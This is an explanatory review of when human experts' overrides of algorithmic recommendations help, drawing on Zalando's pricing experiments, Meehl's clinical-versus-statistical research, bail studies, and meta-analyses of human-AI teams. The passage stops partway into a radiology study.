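# Human Overrides of Algorithmic Recommendations in Expert Decisions

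## What an override is and why organisations allow it

Many organisations have a statistical model recommend a decision and let a trained person change it before it takes effect. An override occurs when the person's final decision differs from the recommendation. Retailers set prices this way, judges see risk scores before deciding whom to release, and doctors read scans alongside a computer's diagnosis. Social scientists have compared formulas with expert judgement since the 1920s, and economists have more recently run experiments inside firms. An organisation may still not know whether its own overrides help.

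Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, was in that position. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model forecast weekly demand for each product in each country at 15 possible discount levels, between 0% and 70%. The model then picked the discount that was forecast to earn the most profit within a revenue target. That discount stood unless a category manager, a fashion specialist in charge of one part of the range, changed it. Suppose the model sets a 20% discount on a winter jacket in Germany, and the manager, who has noticed shoppers tiring of the style, raises it to 40%. If the jacket sells, the manager may have cleared stock that would otherwise have sat in a warehouse, or may have given away a fifth of the list price to people who would have bought the jacket at 20% off. The sales record doesn't show which, because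 it covers only what happened at 40%. What would have happened at 20% is called the counterfactual.

Changes of this kind made up about 7% of Zalando's daily price observations and affected about 15% of its revenue. The company had a standard measure of pricing efficiency but had never applied it to its managers' changes, and it learned what they were worth only through two field experiments that blocked some of them. According to *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (2026), a newer algorithm now handles most of the algorithmic pricing decisions for Zalando's sales campaigns, while the pricing teams focus on strategic oversight.

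### The terms

The *model* is the statistical or machine-learning system that produces the prediction or recommendation. The *reviewer* is the person who sees the recommendation and can change it. An *override* is a final decision by the reviewer that differs from the recommendation. *Adherence* is the share of recommendations that reviewers leave unchanged.

*Private information* means facts relevant to the outcome that the reviewer has and the model does not, such as the manager's sense that a style is going out of fashion. *Noise* is variation in a person's judgements that is unrelated to the outcome. For example, the same manager might have chosen 30% for the same jacket on a different afternoon.

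Adherence is easy to compute, so it tends to be the first number an organisation looks at. It measures how often reviewers follow the model's recommendations, but not how good the resulting decisions are. Reviewers may accept recommendations because the model is good or because they have stopped checking them.

### Four arrangements that look alike

People use "human in the loop" for several different designs. In the loosest, the system only gives advice. In 2010 Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, introduced a system that recommended clearance prices to each country's manager, who could refuse them. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) reports that managers ignored the recommendations more often than the company wanted. Among franchises, adherence was 46.4% before a redesign of the screen.

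At Zalando, the model's price was the default, so a manager who did nothing because they were busy or indifferent produced the same result as one who fully agreed with it. About 93% of daily price observations had no human change. The gap between 93% and 46.4% is therefore not evidence that Zalando had the better model.

Routing sends some cases to the model and others to a person, instead of having both decide every case. It can look similar to advice, as a laboratory experiment on pricing, *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), shows. Participants set prices for a firm and chose before each period whether to use an algorithm. In one version, they could override its price at any time. In the other, the algorithm set every price until the period ended, so participants could not override it and used their judgement only in choosing whether to hand over that period's decisions.

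Averaging combines the model's number and the person's number by a fixed rule. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) discusses a 1990 study of business predictions by Blattberg and Hoch, who recommended giving the model and the manager equal weight. Under this rule, neither can overrule the other, because each always counts for half.

### When an override can help

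*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk assessment in criminal courts, compares how a model and a judge predict an outcome Y, such as whether a released defendant fails to appear. The model's prediction is f(X), where X is recorded facts such as age, charges and prior record. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε). U is private information that no database holds, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε is noise, such as the judge's fatigue or a defendant's demeanour that carries little information about risk.

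The condition for a useful override can be stated exactly in a simplified case where U, measured by its effect on the outcome, averages zero and the model already makes the best use of X. The model's error is then U, which it misses, plus whatever nobody could have foreseen. A reviewer who shifts the recommendation by U + ε replaces U with ε in the error. If U and ε are independent, this lowers the average squared error only when the variance of U exceeds the variance of ε.

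If private information typically moves the right answer by 3 points and noise typically moves the reviewer by 4, overriding raises the avoidable squared error from 9 to 16, even though the reviewer knows something true and relevant that the model has missed. An adjustment 36% as large would lower the error to 5.76, because it reduces the error from noise by more than it adds by using only part of the information. The size of an override therefore matters as well as its direction.

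Real reviewers also handle X differently from the model, which is why Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write g and not f. Zalando's category managers chose one discount for a product across all countries, while the model set a separate one for each. A manager who acted on a sound insight about a trend therefore also discarded the model's separate discounts for Germany and Italy. But if reviewers step in only where U is large, the calculation favours overrides more than if they adjust every case. Much of the argument about overrides depends on whether people can identify the cases where U is large.

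### Clinical against statistical prediction

The American psychologist Paul Meehl made the classic version of this argument in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He used "clinical prediction" to mean a forecast that a specialist makes informally in their head, and "statistical prediction" to mean a forecast produced by a rule from the recorded frequencies of past outcomes. He asked which is more accurate when both use the same data and there are few possible outcomes. An appraisal of his work, *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), credits him with making that question central to applied psychology.

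His earliest example came from Illinois, where the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored prisoners in the 1920s by adding up one point or zero for each of 21 factors. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, retells the comparison with two prison psychiatrists. When the psychiatrists thought a man was unlikely to violate parole, one was right in 85% of cases and the other in 80%. When they thought a man was likely to violate it, they were right in 30% and 51% of cases. Burgess's method was right for 86% of the men it rated unlikely to violate parole and 51% of those it rated likely to. It also produced a prediction for every man, whereas the psychiatrists could record a case as uncertain.

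Later reviews found the same pattern on a larger scale. A meta-analysis of 136 predictions, published by Grove and colleagues in 2000, found mechanical methods clearly ahead in 46%, clinicians clearly ahead in fewer than 6%, and the two within about five percentage points of each other in 48%. In a 2006 meta-analysis of 48 predictions, 52% favoured statistics, 10% favoured clinicians and 38% were roughly level. The formula often only matches the expert, but that still matters to an organisation that pays for the expert's time.

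Recht argues that the result follows almost by definition from how researchers score predictions. Among people who share the same recorded facts x, the outcome occurs for some fraction q. Anyone working only from x must give all of them the same prediction p, and the average score is q·S(p,1) + (1−q)·S(p,0), where S is the scoring rule. The best p therefore depends only on q, and under the common Brier score, (p−y)², it equals q. The best possible prediction is then a rate, which a statistical formula estimates from past cases. An expert with the same facts can at best match it. The argument assumes that the future resembles the past, and Recht stresses how often that assumption fails. Populations change, and medical risk scores can stay in use for decades after they have stopped working.

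It also requires both sides to have the same facts, and reviewers defend their overrides on the ground that they have more. Dawes and colleagues reviewed the literature with this in mind. In many studies the experts saw everything the formula used and more, yet the formula still predicted better. Pennsylvania's parole interviewers, for example, met the prisoners and knew their records. Among those released, none of the interviewers' ratings correlated with any of the main outcomes by more than 0.06, while a formula with three variables reached 0.22, which is still weak. The exceptions came mostly from medicine. In one study an intensive-care doctor who had examined the patients predicted better than a scoring system called APACHE-II, though a successor system later outperformed such judgements.

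### The broken leg

Meehl accepted that a person can see what a formula misses. In his example, an actuarial table gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on any Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this should lower the estimate to nearly zero. A broken leg is too rare to be in the table, but it can be checked, and it will almost certainly keep him from going. In the notation above, U is very large and ε hardly matters.

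But most things that strike a reviewer as special are not like this. Meehl proposed recording how often clinicians are right when they insist that a case is different, and ignoring the claim if the table does better on those same cases. Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so their changes introduce more errors than they correct.

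Arithmetic shows how easily that happens. Suppose a rule gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases right and a reviewer reverses 20 of its answers. If the reviewer is no better than chance at spotting the rule's mistakes, on average 14 of those answers were correct and 6 were wrong, so accuracy falls to 62. Accuracy stays at 70 only if 10 of the 20 were wrong, so to improve on the rule, the reviewer has to find cases in which it is more likely to be wrong than right.

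The experiments that Dawes and colleagues describe offer limited support for this. In one, researchers truthfully told people that a simple rule about team standings picked baseball's most valuable player 70% of the time. Participants who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less, and both groups did worse than the rule alone. In an earlier experiment, psychiatric experts given a simple diagnostic rule also did worse than the rule alone. Dawes and colleagues concede that researchers had tested this in only a few settings, and in none of them did the experts have much real private information.

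Dawes's experience with graduate admissions at Oregon suggests that exceptions seem so common because a strength that looks remarkable in one file can be ordinary among all the applicants. He told colleagues that a formula would screen out weak applicants, then quietly put back any rejected applicant who seemed to have a special strength. His colleagues rated none of these applicants high enough to have a chance. For each one, an applicant above the cut-off had a comparable strength.

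Research on expert judgement supports the same conclusion. Psychologists split judgements into a part that a simple weighted sum of the recorded facts reproduces, a random part, and a consistent remainder that presumably reflects intuition about patterns. Only the weighted-sum part correlated with outcomes. Because these studies used recorded facts, they are evidence against an expert's special reading of those facts, but they don't show whether unrecorded information is valuable. An organisation therefore has a much better reason to allow an override when the expert knows something that is not in the data than when the expert reads the same data differently.

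Dawes and colleagues would go further and have experts add what they know to the model, where its value can be tested. This works for facts that recur. Recht notes that it has also become easier, because language models can process health records that no formula in Meehl's day could have used. Each addition leaves experts with less information that the model lacks, so an override policy that made sense for an old model may not suit its replacement.

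### Reasons that have little to do with accuracy

Organisations also keep reviewers for other purposes, which a reviewer may serve without improving average accuracy. The law often assigns a decision to a particular person or body. For example, a judge decides on release whatever the risk score is, and Pennsylvania's parole board is ultimately responsible for parole. These decision-makers may also have aims that the model wasn't built to address. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that judges can weigh deterrence or retribution, so a departure from a risk score isn't necessarily a forecasting error.

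A more practical reason to allow overrides is that they can make people more willing to use an algorithm. People often distrust algorithms, and Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite experiments in which people were less averse to an algorithm when they could make small changes to its output. Zara let its managers deviate from recommendations as a matter of strategy. If a model would otherwise go unused, the benefit of the recommendations that people do follow may outweigh the harm from some bad overrides.

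Organisations also allow overrides to protect against a model that fails outright. Automatic pricing once listed a textbook at $23 million, and another failure priced thousands of products at £0.01 and lost some small vendors up to £100,000. Preventing one such disaster could outweigh the losses from many mediocre overrides. But automatic limits can also guard against these failures, and human review is not always a good safeguard. Zalando's system had fixed limits on the size of a discount and on how far a price could move in a week, and these applied to every product at all hours. Its human approval step was coarser. Pricing managers approved or rejected the category managers' changes in batches that could include thousands of products, checking only that the overall discount level suited the country. Such a review can stop a sale that is too generous overall, but would probably miss a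 single badly mispriced product.

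## How to measure whether overrides help

An override helps if it leads to a better outcome than the model's recommendation would have. Records don't include that second outcome, so measuring whether overrides help mostly means estimating it.

### The procedure

The organisation should start by logging the model's recommendation before the reviewer acts, because firms retrain their models and overwrite old outputs, after which nobody can tell which decisions were overrides. The log should also cover cases in which the reviewer sees no recommendation. In these cases, the model runs in the background and the system stores what the model would have recommended. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) calls this silent deployment.

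The organisation should log the final decision and the reviewer's reason, written down at the time. It can then check whether overrides made for a particular reason, such as a fashion trend, do better than other overrides, as Meehl proposed for clinicians' exceptions. Records of what the reviewer knew are also useful. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail in a large US city where judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing began. They coded those reports, which let them examine facts that the judges had seen but the algorithm had not used, such as whether a defendant was homeless.

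The organisation then decides what counts as success, over what period, and whose costs matter. It should do this before anyone looks at the results, because someone with enough measures to choose from can make almost any policy look good. After that, it estimates what would have happened without the override, compares that with what did happen, and subtracts the cost of review.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations and reviewers override 100 of them. Forty of the overrides each earn €500 more than the recommendation would have, and the other 60 each earn €300 less. The gains total €20,000 and the losses €18,000, so the overrides add €2,000 even though most of them were mistakes. But the reviewers had to check all 1,000 cases to find those 100. If each check costs €5, reviewing costs €5,000, which leaves a net loss of €3,000. The average override gains €20, but it would have to gain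 €50 to cover the cost of reviewing.

No company has these figures, because they require knowing what would have happened without each override. A company can only hope to estimate an average, such as the €20, for all overrides or for some group of them.

### Why overridden and untouched cases differ

To measure whether an override helped, compare what the case earned with what it would have earned under the model's recommendation. Comparing overridden cases with untouched ones can be misleading, because reviewers may step in on cases that were already going badly. Suppose the 900 untouched cases earn €1,000 each on average and the 100 overridden ones earn €620. By that comparison, overriding loses €380 a case. But if the overridden cases would have earned only €600 each under the model, overriding added €20 to each.

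Zalando's figures have the same ambiguity. Huelden and colleagues report that products whose prices were changed by managers brought in about 15% of revenue but only 7% of profit. Managers could only lower the algorithm's price, which cuts the margin on each sale, and they may have picked styles that were selling poorly. The gap between the two percentages therefore doesn't show whether their changes helped.

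Matching each overridden case to one that has the same recorded facts but wasn't overridden doesn't reliably show whether overrides help. If the reviewer acted on information that isn't in the data, the two cases differ in that information.

### Selective labels

In pricing, the company sees some sales whatever price it chooses, but in many other settings, one of the two decisions prevents the outcome from happening. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if a judge releases the defendant. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017).

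The missing outcomes are concentrated in one type of disagreement between expert and model. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a small-loans company that wanted to compare a model with its loan officers. When an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right. When the officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no repayment record. The company could therefore check the model's decisions where it was stricter than the officers, but not where it was more lenient, which was what the company needed to know to expand lending.

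Filling in the missing outcomes with those of similar people is risky because officers and judges see things that the data omit, so the people they refuse may be worse risks than approved people with identical records. An analyst who wants to assume nothing can calculate two extremes, one in which every detained defendant would have behaved if released and one in which none would have. When Angelova and colleagues did this for their bail judges, they found that the share who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%.

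### Goals that the outcome leaves out

A reviewer may have a goal that the outcome measure doesn't capture. A manager who discounts a coat to free warehouse space will look incompetent if the measure is profit over two weeks. The choice of measure can also reverse the conclusion. In Zalando's first experiment, blocking managers' changes raised profit but cut revenue.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) ask researchers to specify the full range of payoffs before comparing a judge with a machine. Bail is unusually well suited to this comparison because the law in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied allowed judges to consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct. Judges might still have cared more about violence than about missed hearings, or about racial fairness as well as accuracy. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis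 with missed hearings alone, new arrests alone and violent arrests alone, then with each offence weighted by its estimated social cost, and then within groups of defendants. They also measured racial disparities in release. Their conclusions barely changed, so these other goals are unlikely to explain the results. Such checks can't rule out a goal that nobody recorded, and they would be less convincing in sentencing, where the law lets judges pursue several aims at once.

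A company can account for reviewers' other goals more easily than a court can. It can ask reviewers beforehand what they are trying to achieve, then either assign each goal a monetary value or report it beside the main outcome.

### Blocking overrides at random

The most direct way to measure what would have happened without an override is to keep the model's recommendation in some cases where a reviewer wanted to change it. Reviewers propose overrides as usual, and the system logs every proposal and randomly selects which ones take effect. Because the selection is random, outcomes in the blocked cases indicate how the overridden cases would have turned out under the model's recommendation.

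In the example, the company might block 50 of the 100 overrides. If the honoured cases average €620 and the blocked ones €600, the company estimates a gain of €20 per override. Reviewers worked on both groups, so this figure doesn't include the cost of review.

Huelden and colleagues used this design at Zalando. Their first experiment ran for 15 days and covered 32,897 products in 12 countries. The category managers didn't know about it, so they had no reason to change what they proposed. To limit the commercial risk, the experiment included only the half of the overrides that a forecast ranked as least promising, so its result can't be applied to the more promising half. A second experiment covered the whole range of overrides. In both, the researchers compared how much each group's results changed once the blocking began, which removes any fixed difference between the groups and some of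 the noise.

The design assumes that blocking one override leaves other cases unaffected, which does not hold for similar products. Suppose the company blocks the discount on one winter jacket and honours it on another, and ten shoppers switch from the first to the second. The comparison shows a gap of 20 sales, although total jacket sales have not changed. Zalando dealt with this by grouping likely substitutes into 5,593 clusters and randomising whole clusters. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) reports that in a fee experiment on Airbnb, the home-rental site, spillovers between listings had a large effect on the estimates, and randomising by cluster reduced the bias.

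Another option is to randomise by location. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes a retailer whose software suggested weak products to remove from its stores, and whose buyers rejected more than half of these suggestions. The researchers Kushwaha and Kesavan had the retailer follow the buyers' overrides in only some locations. With this design, the same policy applies to all the items a customer compares on a shelf.

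An override can also affect other decisions through the algorithm. Zalando's algorithm sets prices under constraints on the assortment as a whole. When the second experiment blocked managers' discounts, the products concerned became more expensive, but the average price across the entire blocked group fell very slightly. Huelden and colleagues think the algorithm was rebalancing the overall price level, in which case the experiment also changed the prices of products that no manager had touched.

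Short tests also miss later consequences, such as stock left over for next season because a discount was blocked. Reviewers who learn that the company is discarding half their changes may put less thought into later ones.

### Using random assignment to reviewers

A court can't cancel a judge's decisions at random, but it may assign cases to judges almost at random. In the bail study, about 60 judges rotated through a court that never closed, so the judge a defendant faced depended largely on the roster. If judges receive similar defendants, researchers can use a lenient judge's cases to learn what would have happened to the kind of people a strict judge detains had they been released.

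Lakkaraju and colleagues turned this into a procedure called contraction. Suppose one judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and another releases 80. The analyst starts with the lenient judge's 90 and has the model detain the ten it rates riskiest. The outcomes of the remaining 80 are all on record, so the analyst can compare their failure rate with that of the stricter judge's 80. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls the method heuristic. One weakness is that the lenient judge has already detained ten people, so the result reflects that judge's decisions as well as the model's.

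Angelova and colleagues also estimate what would happen if judges released everyone. For each judge, they plot the share of defendants released against the failure rate among those released, then fit a line through the judges and extend it to a release rate of 100%. This gives an estimated failure rate of 14.7% for all defendants, while a method that gives more weight to the most lenient judges gives 13.5%. They repeat the exercise for defendants below each risk score. The estimates are more reliable for low-risk defendants, because many judges release nearly all of them and the line has to be extended only a short way.

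These comparisons fail if cases aren't assigned to reviewers at random, for instance if senior doctors take the hardest patients. An analyst can check whether reviewers' cases are similar on recorded facts, as Angelova and colleagues did after allowing for the time of the shift, but can't check whether the cases differ in ways that weren't recorded.

Many such studies also assume that a stricter judge is stricter with everybody, which is false when judges differ in skill. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (2026) gives an example with 600 negligent and 400 diligent people. One judge finds 570 of the negligent and 20 of the diligent liable, 590 in total. A less accurate judge finds 330 of the negligent and 180 of the diligent liable, 510 in total. The first judge looks stricter but wrongly punishes far fewer people. If wrongful punishment makes diligent people careless, they will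 behave better under the first judge, and a researcher may conclude that punishing them works. The method of Angelova and colleagues doesn't need this assumption, but it does assume that the line fitted across judges holds beyond the data.

### Comparing at the same approval rate

An analyst who has estimates of the missing outcomes can compare a reviewer with the model directly. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 of them fail, a failure rate of 20%. If the 80 defendants the model rated lowest-risk had been released instead, 13 would have failed, a rate of 16.25%. At this release rate, the judge's discretion results in three more failures per 100 defendants.

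A comparison between a judge and the model has to use the same release rate for both, or a difference in leniency can look like a difference in skill. A judge who releases more people than the model recommends will usually see more failures, even if the judge ranks people by risk exactly as the model does. At an equal release rate, that judge and the model would release the same people and have identical results. Any difference that remains at equal rates must come from ranking people differently.

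The 13 is an estimate. Suppose the judge and the model agree on releasing 68 people, 9 of whom failed, and the model would also have released 12 people whom the judge detained. The model's total would be 9 failures if none of those 12 would have failed and 21 if all of them would have, so the recorded outcomes alone don't show whether the model beats the judge's 16. Applying the failure rate of the 68 to the 12 gives a total of about 10.6, which understates the model's failures if the judge had good reasons to detain them. Random assignment allows the analyst to estimate a figure like 13.

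The comparison assumes that the judge is trying to prevent the failures it counts. It also takes the judge's release rate as given, so it can't show whether releasing 80 people was right. For individual judges, it is very imprecise. With 80 releases and a failure rate of 20%, the standard error is about 4.5 percentage points, larger than the 3.75-point gap in the example. Angelova and colleagues excluded judges with fewer than 100 cases and still found most individual estimates too noisy to rely on. They therefore applied a statistical correction for noise and reported the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm, about 90%. To check that this reflected skill and not luck, they tested whether judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second.

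### When the experiment changes the reviewer

A court that can't block decisions can still randomise whether the judge sees the recommendation. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show that this gets round part of the selective-labels problem. They count two kinds of error: releasing someone who then fails, and detaining someone who would have behaved. Errors of the second kind can't be observed, but their number equals the number of people who would behave if released, minus the number who were released and did behave. Random assignment makes the number who would behave if released the same on average whether or not the judge sees the recommendation, so this unknown cancels when the analyst subtracts one group's errors from the other's.

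Suppose the judge releases 80 of 100 defendants without the recommendation and 16 fail, and releases 76 of 100 with it and 12 fail. In both groups, 64 released people behave. The recommendation therefore prevents four errors per 100 cases, regardless of how many detained people would have behaved. This conclusion assumes that defendants don't know whether the judge saw the recommendation, since knowing might change their behaviour. The analyst must also include the cases in which the judge ignored the recommendation, because judges choose which ones to ignore.

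This design measures whether the model's recommendations improve the judge's decisions, but not whether the judge's overrides improve on the model's recommendations. It gives only a range for how well the model would perform alone, and that range is wide when the judge detained many people whom the model would have released.

It also assumes that showing a recommendation in one case doesn't affect decisions in the next. Raji and Liu (2025) doubt this in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. In the Wisconsin trial that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed, a single judge saw risk scores only for even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat everyone alike might largely ignore a score that is missing half the time. Raji and Liu model the chance that a judge follows a recommendation they disagree with as b + a × (the share of past cases with a recommendation).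 If b is 0.2 and a is 0.4, the judge follows 40% of such recommendations in a trial that shows them in half of cases, and 60% when the court shows them in every case. The trial would then find only two-thirds of the effect on decisions that recommendations would have if shown in every case.

Other reactions push the estimate in the opposite direction. If reviewers can act on only so many high-risk warnings, they will respond more in a trial that shows them half the warnings than in full use. Reviewers may also lose trust as they see the model make mistakes, so a trial of a weak model can understate the effect of a better one. Raji and Liu simulated all three reactions with the Wisconsin data, and in one group of defendants the estimated effect changed up to tenfold. The simulations show how much the trial's design could matter if judges react as assumed, but they don't show that judges react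 this way. The trial's original analysis found no sign of spillover between cases. Raji and Liu reply that its test couldn't detect a reaction to the share of cases with scores, because it reshuffled the order of cases but kept that share fixed.

One remedy is to randomise reviewers instead of cases, so that some always see recommendations and others never do. Wang and Baiocchi add reviewers who start or stop at staggered dates. Comparing new users with people who have never used the model gives the immediate effect, and comparing long-standing users with new ones gives the effect of habit. These add up to the total effect. If a model at first prevents five errors per 100 cases but habit then causes four, the total effect is one error prevented. An organisation that saw only the total might replace a good model when the problem is that reviewers have stopped checking it. Results from reviewers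 who have just lost access show whether their own skills have declined. The drawback of this design is that the estimate of each effect is noisier. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with repeated exposure at all.

### How many overrides a test needs

All of these effects are hard to detect when overrides are rare. Suppose profit in the worked example has a standard deviation of €400 per case. With 50 honoured and 50 blocked overrides, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of €80, four times the €20 gain the company is looking for. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about 6,300 overrides in each group, which takes about 126,000 recommendations if one in ten is overridden.

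If the test includes cases that no reviewer wanted to change, the average gain falls to €2 a case, and the test needs about 1.26 million recommendations. The company can exclude those cases only if it has logged the blocked proposals, because otherwise it can't tell which cases in the blocked group a reviewer wanted to change.

Zalando's second experiment covered around five million product-country combinations, and managers' changes affected about 7% of them. Even within that 7%, the estimated effect of blocking the changes on profit was too noisy to distinguish from zero. Randomising by cluster usually adds noise, since results for products in the same cluster tend to rise and fall together.

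Companies can pool several tests. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* combined 23 comparisons of algorithmic with manual pricing, each lasting 4 to 10 days and together covering 6.2 million articles. Pooling works best when the effect is similar across tests. Companies can also test whether the gain from overrides is large enough to justify review, rather than whether it is above zero. If review costs €5 a case, the company needs to know whether the average override gains €50. Distinguishing a true gain of €20 from €50 takes about 56,000 recommendations, fewer than half as many as distinguishing it from zero.

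Larger samples do little to help evaluate overrides meant to prevent rare disasters. If a model makes a disastrous error once in 10,000 recommendations, a sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of containing one. An organisation that keeps reviewers for this purpose would learn more by planting errors in a trial run and counting how many the reviewers catch.

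## When a person and a model together beat the better of the two

Researchers judge a person working with a model by one of two standards. *Augmentation* means that the person does better with the model than alone. *Synergy* means that the person and the model together do better than either does alone. Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 70 of 100 patients correctly, a model gets 80 right, and the doctor gets 76 right after seeing the model's answers. This is augmentation without synergy, so a hospital that cared only about accuracy would do better to use the model alone.

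The comparison with the model alone matters most for judging overrides. The doctor's final answers differ from the model's only where the doctor overrode it, so the drop from 80 to 76 is the net effect of the overrides. The doctor changed four more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A study that only compared doctors with and without the model would show a gain of six patients but not the loss from overrides.

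### The average result

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, a model alone and the two together. Because the experiments scored different things, such as accuracy, error and quality, they converted every result to an effect size called Hedges' g. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.64 is a gain of 6.4 points.

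People did better with a model than without one, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g). But a person and a model together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, that is a loss of 2.3 points.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the model performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both, with a margin of 0.46 over people alone. When the model did, the combination beat people alone by 0.74 but fell 0.54 short of the model. Based on the last two figures, letting people decide appears to have given up roughly 40% of the model's lead over them.

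Two experiments are easy to compare because the model was right 73% of the time in both. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the model, so departing from its answers led to four fewer correct answers per 100 reviews than the model alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the model, so departing from its answers led to 17 more correct answers per 100 birds.

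Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. Part of the pattern would appear even if they were wrong, because when a model is more accurate, people have fewer of its mistakes to correct and more of its right answers to override by mistake.

The kind of task mattered too. When people chose from a fixed set of options, as most reviewers do, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.27. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination was 0.19 ahead, but that estimate is based on only 34 results and the true difference could easily be zero. Showing people the model's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no clear difference.

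### The 2026 update

The 2024 review covered studies published up to June 2023, most of which used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a successor in which AI agents find new papers, extract the results and repeat the analysis on a schedule. The successor covers only generative AI, such as language models. Its run of 26 October 2026 included 1,955 effects from 420 papers, and people again did better with the AI than alone, by 0.53.

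Only 171 of those effects came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone. In these, the combination fell short of the better of the two by 0.35. The first review also found a shortfall, and the studies in this one are almost all new and use newer systems. The results don't establish that the shortfall has grown, because the margins of error overlap and leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces it to 0.20.

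The 2024 review found only three experiments that assigned different parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance, too few to support a conclusion. In the update, dividing the work between them was associated with more augmentation and more synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues call this comparison exploratory. They made many such comparisons without correcting for the number, and experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways. The finding therefore doesn't show that dividing the work caused the better results, but it is a good reason to test such designs, including ones that route whole cases to either the person or the AI.

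The update has other weaknesses. It includes only peer-reviewed papers in English, and because peer review takes time, many of the systems studied are probably well behind current ones. Fewer than a tenth of its effects bear on synergy, and the experiments that produced them may be unusual. The agents may also have missed studies or misread them. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a second agent from a different developer found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in another 30. These checks make gross errors unlikely, but they covered only a small part of the collection.

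### Whether the benchmark is fair

Both reviews compare the combination with whichever performer scored higher, which makes the combination look slightly worse than it is. If a person and a model are equally good but each score contains some luck, the higher score will tend to be the luckier one, so a combination exactly as good as either will seem to fall short. The bias is about 0.08 in g if each average comes from 50 participants. It is smaller when one performer is clearly better, because luck then rarely decides which one scores higher. The bias may therefore explain some of the 0.23 shortfall, but hardly any of the 0.54 shortfall against stronger models.

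An organisation that has never tested its model against its reviewers doesn't know which is better. Combining the two may be a reasonable way to avoid picking the worse one, if the combination performs nearly as well as the better one. This reason no longer applies once the organisation has run the test.

Reporting only whether a team achieved synergy can also mislead. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity, another word for synergy, as a yes-or-no property of an arrangement on a particular dataset. By that definition, a team that falls half a point short fails just as one that falls 20 points short does, and the same team might pass on next year's cases. The size of the gap and the kind of error are more useful. Vaccaro and colleagues note that people may be worth including even if they lower average accuracy, provided that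 they prevent rare and very harmful mistakes. Where law or safety rules out using the model alone, augmentation is the more relevant standard.

A larger problem is that most of the experiments tested advice rather than overrides. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after receiving the model's input, so overriding was possible. But participants in most of the experiments had to answer every case, unlike Zalando's category managers. Many were students or online workers, who often had little private information to add. Experts who step in only when they know something extra could do better than these averages suggest.

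Participants also had little chance to learn when the model was wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. The typical study lasted one session, had about 30 cases and gave participants no feedback on the right answers. Only ten papers included conditions with this feedback. Synergy averaged 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. In experiments that explained the model's answers, the averages were 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it.

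None of these studies assigned feedback at random, so something else that varied between them may explain the difference. If feedback is the cause, many real reviewers are at a disadvantage. A loan officer, for example, never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports an experiment on managing stock in which people working with a language model scored about 10% higher than the better of the two did separately. The people and the model had the help of a conventional optimisation algorithm throughout.

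### Radiologists and a model's predictions

Medicine has some of the most detailed evidence on why combinations fall short. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. They saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with a model's estimate of the probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included test results and the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the X-ray. The model did not use the history, so it was private information for the radiologists who saw it. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured error as the distance from the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

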